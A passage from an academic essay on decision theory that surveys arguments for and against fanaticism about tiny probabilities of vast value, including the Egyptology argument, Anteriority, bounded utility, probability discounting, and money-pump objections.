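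Anti-fanatics face a similar problem when they are uncertain about the past. Barrett gives a small numerical example, which also works as a story about Egypt. A donor can save one person for certain or take a 20% chance of saving 1,000. A 20% chance isn't tiny, but it keeps the table short, and the same construction works for a one-in-a-billion chance with a billion columns. Suppose the donor prefers the safe option. She also doesn't know how many people once lived happily in a remote Egyptian village. There are five possibilities, each with a probability of 20%:

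| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers in the past | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Saved by the safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saved by the gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If she counts only the people she might save, she prefers the safe option. If she counts the villagers too, the safe option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 happy lives, and the gamble gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000. The gamble is then better by stochastic dominance. Her uncertainty about the villagers has reversed her choice, even though nothing she does can affect them.

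This argument relies on separability as well as stochastic dominance. Separability is the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to both options never changes which is better. Beckstead and Thomas use similar reasoning to show that an anti-fanatic must sometimes deny that a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives is better, only because of people who might exist in a distant galaxy she can't reach.

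In the table, the villagers' numbers happen to depend on the same facts as the gamble, but Wilkinson's own version doesn't need this coincidence. The donor's uncertainty about the past can be unrelated to her gamble, provided it is wide enough and allows for extremely good and extremely bad possibilities. Suppose she must choose between saving one person and a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize. Her uncertainty is wide enough if it follows a Cauchy distribution and she is only 50% confident that she knows the value of the past to within a billion lives either way. Saving one person then hardly changes her chance of reaching any given total. If the prize is large enough, the gamble raises each of those chances by more, so it dominates.

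### Knowing what one would think after years of research

Wilkinson's Indology argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which archaeologists know less than about Egypt. Suppose the donor's uncertainty about life there is wide enough to make the gamble dominate. She could spend years on excavation and find out exactly how well those people lived. Once she knew, the past would add a fixed amount to both options, and she would again think the gamble no better than the safe option. She knows in advance that this would happen whatever the excavations showed, yet she has to prefer the gamble until she has done the work. Wilkinson finds this requirement more absurd than fanaticism.

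One way to resist the Indology argument is to hold that a known past can make a difference, as some people whose utility has an upper limit will. Suppose the person in the earlier example, whose utility for n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000,000), counts everyone who has ever lived happily. She can add a billion happy lives for certain or take a 40% chance of adding a trillion. If nobody else has ever lived, the sure billion has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble about 0.4, so she takes the sure billion. If ten billion people have already lived happily, the figures are about 0.917 and 0.945, so she gambles. She escapes the Indology argument because learning about the past can change her choice. But her choice now depends on how many people actually lived long ago, which is the more severe form of the Egyptology problem.

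The other way to resist is to reject the principle that connects the donor's present judgement with her later ones. Philosophers call this a reflection principle. Wilkinson needs the version that if one option would be no better than another whatever one learned, it is no better now.

### Russell's reply and Wilkinson's repair

Russell argues that neither separability nor this reflection principle can support fanaticism. Separability fails for a reason unrelated to anti-fanaticism. Wilkinson illustrates this in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* with the St. Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with each further toss.

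Someone tosses a coin to decide whether a game takes place. With a bet on heads, the game happens if the coin lands heads, and otherwise nobody gains anything. A bet on tails is the reverse. The two bets are equally good. Now add a second bet on heads to each, perhaps in another galaxy, which depends on the same coin and pays the same prize whenever it wins. By separability, the two combinations should also be equally good. But their results, in happy lives, are:

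| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bets on heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| One bet on each side | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Stochastic dominance implies that one bet on each side is better. So if there is no limit to how much good there can be, separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other, and most people would rather give up separability. Beckstead and Thomas anticipated that separability might have exceptions, but they thought the violations forced on anti-fanatics were especially bad. Russell doubts that this helps much, because if distant events can affect a choice in one case, people should trust their intuitions less in other cases.

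The reflection principle is an even weaker reason to accept fanaticism, because fanatics have to violate it. A fanatic who can play one of two separate St. Petersburg games prefers the one with slightly larger prizes, by dominance, yet she would swap any result of that game for a turn at the other. Like someone who rejects fanaticism, she prefers something now that she knows she won't prefer after learning more. Becoming a fanatic, as the Indology argument recommends, therefore wouldn't let people satisfy the principle.

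Russell also partly rebuilds the argument with a reflection principle that covers only a finite number of possible answers. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, so that no lives have a utility of −1, one life −1/2, two lives −1/4, and so on. Utility never rises above zero, so someone with these preferences isn't fanatical about gains. The known past doesn't matter to her either, because each past life just halves all the utilities. But if the function continues in the other direction, one miserable life has a utility of −2, two have −4 and three have −8, without limit, and she is fanatical about losses. Russell proves, with a few further assumptions, that anyone who accepts the finite principle and ignores the known past must be fanatical about either gains or losses. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The broader versions of these principles count against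 it and the restricted versions support it, so much depends on whether the restrictions can be justified independently.

Wilkinson accepts Russell's result and proposes a narrower principle, that unaffected lives must make no difference when they are statistically unrelated to the options, so that learning about them would reveal nothing about how either option will turn out. This excludes the pairs of bets, which depend on the same coin, and the village in the table. It still covers the wide, unrelated uncertainty about the past, so the Egyptology argument still works. Wilkinson prefers this to restricting the principle to finitely many possibilities, which would allow a present-day choice to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game.

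The restriction also has some independent justification. Whatever the donor imagines learning about Egypt, she faces the same two options, with a constant added to both. Since the comparison is the same each time, it seems safe to conclude that the answer doesn't matter. In Russell's case of the two games, the fanatic's comparison depends on the answer, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

This seems a good reply to Russell, but the repaired argument proves much more than fanaticism. As Wilkinson acknowledges, the weaker principle and stochastic dominance together imply nearly every verdict of expected value theory. Nobody who accepts both could prefer saving ten people for certain to an even chance of saving 21 or nobody. Someone who finds that preference reasonable has grounds to reject the weaker principle that don't depend on tiny probabilities.

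### Everyone's own chances

Tarsney finds a different argument for fanaticism the most compelling, though he ultimately rejects it. Its central principle, Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life, including the chance of never existing. The principle is based on the idea that morality is about what happens to individuals, so a change that alters nobody's prospects can't make things better or worse.

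Suppose the safe option is a world with a billion happy people. The alternative starts with an empty world and ten equally likely states. In each state, a different group of two billion happy people comes into existence. Every result is better than the safe option, so this prospect must be better too. Now move all ten groups into the first state:

| | State 1 | State 2 | … | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
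| Safe option | 1 billion people | 1 billion | … | 1 billion |
| Groups spread out | group 1 (2 billion) | group 2 (2 billion) | … | group 10 (2 billion) |
| Groups moved together | all ten groups (20 billion) | nobody | … | nobody |

Everyone in the ten groups has a 1 in 10 chance of a happy life both before and after the move, so Anteriority implies that the move changes nothing of value. Transitivity then implies that a 10% chance of 20 billion people, with an empty world otherwise, is better than a billion people for certain. With a trillion states and a trillion groups, the same steps give the same result for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

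The argument also assumes that adding enough happy people can make any outcome better than any other. Some philosophers reject this because they think populations of different sizes can't be compared, or that no amount of happiness outweighs certain kinds of suffering. But the assumption may hold even if each additional life adds less value than the one before.

The most doubtful step is the one from the second row to the third. Two billion people are certain to exist when the groups are spread out, but after the move there will probably be nobody. Under Anteriority this difference is irrelevant, because only each person's separate chances matter, not how those chances are correlated.

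With infinitely many states, the premises contradict each other. Let the states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good. One person exists in every state, two more exist from the second state on, four more from the third, and the groups continue to double. In the first prospect, each group is happy in the state where it first appears and miserable in all later ones:

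| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (1 person) | happy | miserable | miserable | … |
| Second group (2 people) | – | happy | miserable | … |
| Third group (4 people) | – | – | happy | … |
| Happy lives minus miserable lives | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | … |

The second prospect swaps happiness and misery throughout. Each person still has the same chances. Someone in the second group, for instance, has a 1/4 chance of happiness, 1/4 of misery and 1/2 of never existing. So by Anteriority the two prospects are equally good. But the first always results in one more happy life than miserable lives, and the second always results in the reverse. Every result of the first is better than every result of the second, so the first must be better.

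A defender can limit Anteriority to finite cases, which are all that the argument for fanaticism uses. Tarsney thinks the contradiction shows a deeper mistake. Comparing each person's chances requires identifying the same person across possible worlds, and he doubts that any facts about this are substantial enough to matter morally. He doesn't expect everyone to agree, and the doubt is more plausible for people who might never exist than for someone like Kayla's grandfather, who exists whether or not she goes to the party.

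Tarsney's other objection doesn't depend on infinity or on views about identity. In his example, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one spacecraft, which could carry a few people to another star. There are two possible designs, and which one will work depends on which of two equally likely theories of physics is true. If the first theory is true, only Design 1 will work, and the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, too far away to contact. If the second is true, only Design 2 will work, and humans are probably alone in the universe.

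| | Universe full of life | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | Humanity survives, and so do the others | No intelligent life survives anywhere |
| Design 2 | Humanity dies out, but the others survive | Humanity survives |

The choice makes no difference to anyone's individual chances, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, even if it meant a small extra tax on everyone, because it nearly guarantees that intelligent life will continue somewhere. A fanatic may call this preference a mistake, since both designs have the same expected number of happy lives. But many people who have no view about fanaticism will probably share the preference, and if Anteriority rules it out, the principle is not as uncontroversial as it looks.

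The spacecraft case also bears on the Egyptology argument. The only reason to prefer Design 2 is the existence of distant civilisations that humanity cannot affect. Anyone who shares Tarsney's preference therefore already lets lives she cannot affect influence her choice. The case does not refute Wilkinson's restricted principle, because the existence of those civilisations depends on the same physics that determines which design works.

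### Problems that fanatics share

Barrett argues that several of these problems are no reason to become a fanatic, because fanatics have them too. This clearly holds for full separability, since the contradiction with stochastic dominance arises for anyone who thinks value has no limit. It also holds for the reflection principle behind the Indology argument.

Some fanatics also let the known past affect their choices. One example is a person who ranks prospects by the expected square root of their value, counting every happy life in history. If nobody else has ever lived, she will choose saving 100 people for certain over a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million. If a trillion people have already lived happily, she will take the chance. Fanatics, like anti-fanatics, can also be sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For a fanatic, raising the chance of a vast good from zero to one in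 a trillion can matter more than saving a thousand people. Wilkinson finds this less troubling because the change from impossible to possible is a difference in kind.

But the overlap is only partial. A fanatic who maximises expected value can ignore the known past and accept Wilkinson's restricted principle, which no anti-fanatic can do without giving up stochastic dominance. She can also take all 50,000 of the devil's trades and keep both premises of the spectrum argument, while an anti-fanatic who accepts transitivity has to refuse a trade that looks as good as the rest.

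## Decision rules that cap the weight of tiny probabilities

An anti-fanatic needs an alternative to ranking prospects by expected value. She can put a ceiling on utility, so that no prize is large enough to make up for a very small chance of winning it. Or she can leave utility unlimited and ignore very small probabilities, though this is hard to do consistently.

### A ceiling on utility

Take again the person whose utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000,000), which never reaches 1. For her, a gamble with probability p of some prize always has an expected utility below p. If she could save v lives for certain instead, she will refuse any gamble whose chance of success is v/(v + 1,000,000,000) or less, whatever the prize:

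| Lives she can save for certain | Chance that no prize can make good enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 |
| 9 billion | 9 in 10 |

The ceiling blocks long shots because each further life adds less utility than the one before. If she is already saving nine billion people, saving another thousand adds only a hundredth as much utility as saving the first thousand did. Like the square-root ranker, she can explain this as caution about risk, but she is so cautious that she would rather save nine billion people for certain than have a 90% chance of saving 10²⁷ (bottom row).

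Barrett uses a similar case against bounded utility. The malaria charity would still save a thousand people, but the research now has a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Funding the research seems clearly better, yet someone whose utility approaches its ceiling quickly would choose the charity. If her utility for n lives is n/(n + 100), saving a thousand people has a utility of about 0.91, while the research has an expected utility below 0.9, however many lives it might produce.

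She can answer by choosing a function that rises more slowly. If she replaces the 100 in the formula with a billion, she funds the research. But this only moves the problem to larger numbers, and it makes her less resistant to long shots. With 10²², she would fund the research even at the original odds of 10⁻¹⁸.

Barrett's other case concerns someone who counts everyone who exists, not just the people she affects. She is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ happy people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that she is alone in it. She can choose between adding 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big and adding one life if she is alone. Suppose her utility for n lives is −2⁻ⁿ, the function from Russell's argument. In the big world, her utility is already so close to its upper bound that 10⁶⁰ more lives raise it by less than 2 to the power of minus ten billion. If she is alone, one more life raises it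 by 1/4, which is still a far larger gain after she multiplies it by 10⁻¹⁸. So she prefers a tiny chance of adding one life to a near-certain gain of 10⁶⁰. The slower function n/(n + 1,000,000,000) gives the same result once the big world has more than about 10³⁶ people.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a less exotic version. The citizens of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but historians can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a miserable past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. With bounded utility the second policy can be better, because a world with a glorious past is already near the upper bound and has almost no room for improvement. The bound can therefore lead people to chase remote possibilities, which it was meant to prevent.

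An anti-fanatic about losses needs a floor under utility, which is even harder to accept. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compares two prospects that depend on a coin toss. The first leads to many miserable lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second leads to vastly more miserable lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. Close enough to the floor, the extra misery lowers utility so little that the second prospect ranks higher because of the extra lollipop.

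The best defence of bounded utility is that it stays within expected utility theory. It respects transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance, and Kosonen notes that the standard axioms require utility to be bounded. Defenders could add that people have little experience of worlds near the upper bound, so they shouldn't expect their intuitions to be reliable there. This reply helps with the case of 10³⁶ people, but less with the utopians, who are unusual only in how well their lives have gone.

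### Ignoring improbable outcomes and states

Nicolas Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people considering the St. Petersburg game should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea. Monton thinks rationality requires it, while Smith thinks rationality only allows it.

The simplest form of the rule is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compare expected utilities as usual. In Barrett's original choice, this removes the 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the research succeeds. The research then counts as certain to achieve nothing, so the charity has the higher expected utility.

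The French scholars Buffon and Condorcet proposed thresholds in the eighteenth century, and Monton has proposed a much lower one. Kosonen reports their reasons. The last column applies each threshold to a St. Petersburg game that saves 2, 4, 8 lives and so on, in which every possible result adds one life to the expected value.

| | Threshold | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | 13 lives |
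| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 die within a day | 17 lives |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Chance of about fifty tails in a row | About 50 lives |

These are much more sensible valuations than infinity. But the rule depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose a programme will save between one and a million people, with every number equally likely. Each number has a one-in-a-million probability, so Buffon would have to ignore them all, even though the programme will save half a million people on average. Even a certain result, such as saving a particular child, can be divided into countless improbable ones by adding details such as what she eats the next day.

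For the child's case, Kosonen suggests treating two results as different only if the chooser prefers one to the other. This solves the problem with breakfast but not the one with the programme, because saving 500,001 people is better than saving 500,000. The discounter could lower her threshold until some outcomes are no longer ignored. That fails when the possible results form a continuum, as when a dart can land anywhere on a board and every point pays a different amount, because each exact result has a probability of zero.

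The rule also conflicts with dominance. Someone who crosses out a tiny chance of $1,000,000 will be indifferent between having that chance and having nothing. She can fix this by using the crossed-out outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Suppose she ignores outcomes with a probability below 3%:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
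| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is at least as good as A in every column and better in the second. But when she ignores the $100 prizes, A has a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing, while B has a 49% chance of each. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% gives A an expected value of $5.05 and B an expected value of $5. She chooses A, and a tie-breaking rule wouldn't change that because the values aren't equal.

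She could ignore improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. A state is a way the world might be, such as a particular number coming up in a draw. In the table she would ignore the two middle columns for both prospects, find them tied, and let the tiebreaker select B. The difficulty returns when she has to decide what counts as one state. Kosonen's example is a draw from 1 to 100, with a person who ignores states less likely than 2%:

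| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Prospect C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares A with B, each option pays the same on the number 1 as on the number 2, so the two numbers form one state with a 2% probability. She keeps that state, and A has the higher expected value, $20 against $10. When she compares B with C, only the number 1 forms a separate state, with a 1% probability. She ignores it, which leaves B worth $10 and C worth $1. When she compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states of 1% each. She ignores both, which leaves C worth $1 and A worth nothing. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

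When she considers all three prospects together, she ignores both numbers and chooses B. But if someone withdraws C, which she wasn't going to choose, she switches to A.

### Trimming the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, but they reject it too. A tail discounter ranks a prospect's possible results from worst to best and trims a small probability, equal to her threshold, from each end. She then calculates the expected value of the rest and uses the trimmed parts only to break ties.

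Trimming both ends of the distribution solves the problem of the programme that might save any number of lives up to a million. Condorcet's threshold removes about seven numbers from each end and leaves the programme valued at half a million lives. Trimming also handles the prospects that pay $10 and $100. Removing 3% from each end leaves both A and B with a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10, which gives an expected value of about $5.11 once the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%. Full expected value then breaks the tie in favour of B.

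Kosonen describes a similar rule that rounds extreme results instead of removing them. If the chance of winning $100 is too small to count, the discounter treats that result as paying $10, the best prize she has a reasonable chance of reaching. Both prospects then have a 51% chance of $10, worth $5.10, and B again wins the tie.

Tail discounting blocks Barrett's original long shot, provided the threshold is above 10⁻¹⁸. But Barrett finds that a small change to the background reverses the verdict. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy people will exist anyway, whatever the donor does:

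| Probability | Nearly 99% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if she funds the charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ + 1,000 |
| Total if she funds the research | 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

With either choice, there is now at least a 1% chance of 10²⁷ lives. No sensible threshold is as high as 1%, so utopia no longer counts as an extreme result. The research raises the probability of utopia by 10⁻¹⁸, and she has to count that increase in full. That increase is worth a billion lives in expectation, against a thousand for the charity, so she funds the research.

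Yet her donation still has a one in a billion billion chance of achieving anything, and a thousand people will still die if she gives it to the research. This is a serious weakness in practice, because many people think humanity has at least a small chance of a vast and happy future. For them, tail discounting would do little to block long shots at bringing about that future. It would mainly block long shots at outcomes that are almost certainly out of reach whatever anyone does. Its advantage is that it never violates stochastic dominance.

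### Discounting tiny chances of making a difference

Barrett leans towards a rule that reverses this trade-off. A difference-making discounter's baseline is what would happen regardless of her choice. In each state, she subtracts the baseline from each option's result, then applies tail discounting to what remains. In the last table, subtracting the 10²⁷ people who may exist anyway leaves the charity with a thousand lives for certain and the research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10²⁷. She ignores that chance and funds the charity, however likely utopia is for other reasons.

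The rule fits the idea that distant lives nobody can affect shouldn't influence a choice, which was the basis of the Egyptology argument. But it can require choosing a stochastically dominated option. For the donor who knew nothing about an ancient village, the gamble's totals stochastically dominated the safe option's. If the chance of winning were small enough, a difference-making discounter would subtract the villagers from the totals and still take the safe option.

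Barrett replies by citing the pairs of bets on one coin, where dominance conflicts with separability. Someone who thinks only the differences between the bets matter has a reason to reject dominance in that case. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on infinite gambles, whereas the village example needs only a finite table. Giving up dominance in the village example seems a serious drawback.

The rule also makes choices depend on where someone starts. Barrett illustrates this with three prospects and a person who values money in proportion to its amount. Suppose she ignores any chance below 6%:

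| | Chance of $1,000,000 | Certain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 100% | $0 |
| Medium | 95% | $50 |
| Hot | 90% | $100 |

If she has Cold, moving to Medium brings $50 and a 5% risk of losing almost a million dollars. She ignores the risk and pays a small fee to switch. Medium is now her baseline, and she pays to move to Hot for the same reason. But compared with Hot, Cold offers an extra 10% chance of a million dollars, which is too large to ignore, so she pays a third fee to return to Cold.

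Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that discounters face this kind of choice in general. They need a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore, and that procedure will either produce fanatical verdicts itself or lead to circular preferences. Tail discounting with a 1% chance of utopia in the background is an example of the first problem, and Cold, Medium and Hot are an example of the second.

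### Ignoring what one knows will not happen

The philosopher Frank Hong has proposed using knowledge instead of a numerical threshold. A person ignores every possibility that she knows will not come about and maximises expected utility over the rest. If the donor knows that the research will fail, she gives its success no weight. Kosonen mentions the approach as one option for people dissatisfied with other forms of discounting. Hong's approach removes the same possibilities from every option, so it avoids the unequal trimming that made A look better than B.

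It isn't clear, though, that people have the right knowledge. Many philosophers deny that someone who holds one of a billion tickets in a fair lottery knows, before the draw, that hers will lose. She has only the odds to go on, and the winning ticket has the same odds. If these philosophers are right, a ticket in a 10¹⁸-ticket lottery with a large enough prize would still be worth any sacrifice. If they are wrong, and she can know that her ticket will lose, she can apparently know the same about every other ticket, and so conclude that no ticket will win, which is false.

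We can also rule out too much on the basis of what we know. Suppose Kayla has had the same cough every spring for ten years. In ordinary conversation we would say she knows it is her allergies. But if she sets aside the possibility of COVID-19 altogether, she has no reason to miss a party, even if catching it would kill her grandfather.

A defender of the rule can answer that knowledge depends on what is at stake. With her grandfather's life at risk, Kayla no longer knows that the cough is harmless, so she has to take seriously the possibility that it isn't. This is plausible, but it could bring back fanaticism. If a large enough loss can take away Kayla's knowledge, a large enough prize could take away the donor's knowledge that the research will fail. To avoid this, the defender has to explain which knowledge high stakes can undermine and which they can't.

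### Where the threshold lies

Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 looks oddly precise, and nobody has offered a principled reason for any other exact number. Monton answers that the threshold is subjective, so each person may set her own, within reason. Kosonen finds this reasonable for personal preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect really is better.

Any exact threshold also has strange implications for probabilities close to it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a tail discounter must say that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent. She also remains fanatical about probabilities above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, she would give up any sure good, however large,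 for a 0.000011 chance of some large enough finite prize, which is hardly less reckless than doing so for a 0.00001 chance.

Barrett answers that the boundary is vague, which removes the need for an exact number but doesn't help much with the last point. If one in a billion is clearly above the vague region, a tail discounter with unlimited utility must sacrifice any number of lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough others. If she raises the threshold to prevent this, she will ignore risks that sensible people worry about. Bounded utility avoids this problem because the smallest chance worth taking rises with the size of the certain good given up for it, but the height and shape of the utility curve are just as arbitrary as a threshold.

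Small risks also add up. Suppose someone uses Buffon's threshold and has a job with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing her each day. She ignores the risk every morning, but over 14,600 days, or about forty years, her chance of dying from it is about 52%. When Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about repeated choices, Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. On their view, she should consider the risk over her whole career.

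This is surely right about the career, but it means that whether a chance is small enough to ignore depends on how people group their choices. If the group includes similar choices by other people, a long shot that a billion donors take is much more likely to succeed at least once, and it may no longer be negligible for any of them. If the group includes only her own choices, a billion people could each ignore a one-in-a-billion risk of setting off the same disaster, and together they would more likely than not cause it. Bounded utility needs no grouping, because someone who uses it gives every risk its full probability.

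### Kosonen's money pumps

Grouping similar choices does not protect discounters from Kosonen's money pump, which uses a single gamble. The pump works because discounters violate independence. A risk too small to count as part of a larger gamble can become large enough to count as the gamble unfolds.

Suppose a discounter ignores chances below 2% and is offered a ticket that pays $1 in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, someone tosses a coin, and she wins $1 on heads and loses $1,000,000 on tails. She therefore has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. She ignores the loss, so she values the ticket at 99 cents. A safer ticket would pay $1 in the same 98% of cases and nothing otherwise. She values that one at 98 cents, so she prefers the ticket that could lose her $1,000,000.

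The dealer now offers to make her choice of the dangerous ticket final for half a cent. If she declines and the 2% case comes up, he will let her out of the coin toss for free. She knows she would accept, because by then the chance of losing a million dollars would be 50%. Declining therefore amounts to taking the safer ticket, which she thinks is worth a cent less, so she pays the half-cent. She could have had the dangerous ticket for nothing by declining both offers, so her payment only removed her chance to escape the coin toss.

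The size of the loss makes no difference to her reasoning. She would pay the same half-cent if tails cost her a billion dollars.

A discounter who uses differences from a baseline can avoid the problem if she already owns the dangerous ticket, since giving it up then looks like a tie and the ticket's full expected value counts against keeping it. Kosonen replies that the problem returns if she doesn't own the ticket and the dealer offers it to her. Resolute choice would also save her the half-cent, but only if she plans to go through with the coin toss and then does. Kosonen thinks no reasonable commitment could justify a 50% chance of losing a million dollars to win one.

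Barrett accepts that discounters can be money-pumped but argues that fanatics are worse off. A fanatic would pay any finite amount to swap the result of a St. Petersburg game for another turn, so a dealer could take far more than half a cent from her. Barrett is right about the sums, but the fanatic's trouble comes from games with infinitely many possible results, which she can hope are a special case. Kosonen's ticket, which works against discounters, needs only a 2% chance and one coin toss. Someone with bounded utility avoids both pumps, because she never ignores the million-dollar loss and never values a game above all of its prizes.

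## Small changes in risk, preference cycles and the permissive middle view

Most of the gambles so far have set a certain good against a tiny chance of an enormous one, but real choices seldom have this form. A candidate may have a 48% chance of winning without a particular supporter's vote, and her vote would raise that chance by a minute amount. Similarly, humanity may well survive without a donor's money and may die out despite it, so her donation can at most change the probability of extinction slightly.

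These cases involve tiny changes in probability but no improbable outcomes. Tarsney thinks that anyone who recoils from fanaticism will recoil here too. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future with 10²⁷ happy lives and will otherwise die out soon. A donor can save a thousand people for certain or raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁸. The expected gain is a billion lives, just as it was when the research was the only hope of utopia, and letting a thousand people die for it seems no more sensible than it did then. An anti-fanatic who objects only to choosing a long shot over a certainty therefore has no objection to most of the expected value reasoning that troubles people in practice.

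People easily miss this because they tend to think about the difference they make. A vote has a tiny chance of deciding the election and otherwise changes nothing, so it seems like an ordinary long shot. Tarsney replies that what ultimately matters is how things turn out. The probability of making a difference may not even be small. If history is sensitive enough to trivial events, everything a person does has a substantial chance of causing extinction and an almost equal chance of preventing it.

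### The general thesis

An anti-fanatic who wants to resist such reasoning needs what Tarsney calls general anti-fanaticism. For gains, this is the view that for some improvement and some probability above zero, a rational person always prefers the improvement to raising the chance of a better outcome by that probability or less, however good that outcome is and however likely it already was. She might always prefer giving someone twenty more happy years to raising the chance of any utopia by one in a trillion. For losses, she might always accept a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of any disaster rather than shorten a happy life by twenty years.

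The improvement has to come whatever else happens, but other things can remain uncertain. A voter who stays home to watch television doesn't know who will win, but she gets her hour of television either way. The earlier, narrow thesis is the special case in which the better outcome would otherwise have had no chance.

Neither bounded utility nor tail discounting satisfies the general thesis in its usual form. A tail discounter gives full weight to a tiny cut in an extinction risk of 50%. Someone with bounded utility who expects humanity to survive and flourish may also prefer a tiny cut in extinction risk to saving one more life, because that life adds almost nothing to a world already near her upper bound.

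### Four steps back to the start

The general thesis leads to circular preferences. Suppose the improvement is saving a thousand people, and call each thousand one unit. Suppose also that the anti-fanatic treats a 25% shift as small, which keeps the table short. The same construction works for a one-in-a-billion shift with a billion columns. The number of units depends on the suit of a card drawn at random:

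| | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step adds one unit to every column and removes four from a single column. To see why she must prefer the second row to the first, imagine a baseline of 0, 4, 4, 4. She could raise the result for spades from 0 to 4, which shifts 25% of the probability to a better outcome and produces the top row. Or she could add one unit whatever the card, which produces the second row. The general thesis requires her to prefer the sure unit. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so she prefers each row to the one above it, even though the last row is the same as the first. If she paid a small fee for each step, she would end up where she started with less money, like the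 academic who kept changing contracts.

The columns need not start out equal. If the four suits begin with 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, the same rule leads her to 1, 4, 3, 2, then to 2, 1, 4, 3, then to 3, 2, 1, 4, and back to 4, 3, 2, 1. Every option along the way offers an equal chance of one, two, three or four units, so she would be paying to swap one lottery for another with exactly the same chances.

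Derek Parfit used a similar argument against the view that one large benefit to a single person outweighs any number of small benefits to others. Suppose a million people face a million choices, each between giving one person an extra year of life, a different person each time, and giving everybody an extra minute. If the year always wins, everyone gains one year instead of the million minutes, or nearly two years, they could have had. A defender of the view can choose a different example and deny that any number of licks of a lollipop adds up to a close friendship. Tarsney points out that the anti-fanatic can't reply this way, because enough small probabilities always add up to certainty.

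### What it would cost to avoid the cycle

Apart from the general thesis, the proof uses three assumptions:

- Acyclicity: someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and so on along a chain doesn't also prefer A to the last item.
- No best outcome: any outcome could be at least a little better.
- Minimal dominance: a rational person prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.

All three assumptions are weaker than the principles in the main arguments for fanaticism. Acyclicity follows from transitivity but requires less, and minimal dominance doesn't cover uncertain prospects. The proof for losses replaces the second assumption with the claim that any outcome could be worse.

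A few people might deny that every outcome could be better. Someone who thinks only suffering matters, and that happiness doesn't count even as a tiebreaker, may regard an empty world as perfect. Leibniz thought the actual world was the best possible. But Tarsney finds it backward to deny that saving a life always makes the world better just because doing so would be convenient for decision theory.

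Giving up minimal dominance would mean setting a level beyond which further improvements add no value. Suppose utility reaches its maximum once a trillion people have long and happy lives. Some improvement is then large enough to bring every outcome up to the maximum, so no shift in probability could be better than that improvement. The general thesis holds without preference cycles. But someone with this utility function is indifferent between a trillion happy people for certain and two trillion, even if choosing two trillion requires no sacrifice, which is hard to accept for anyone who counts each life equally.

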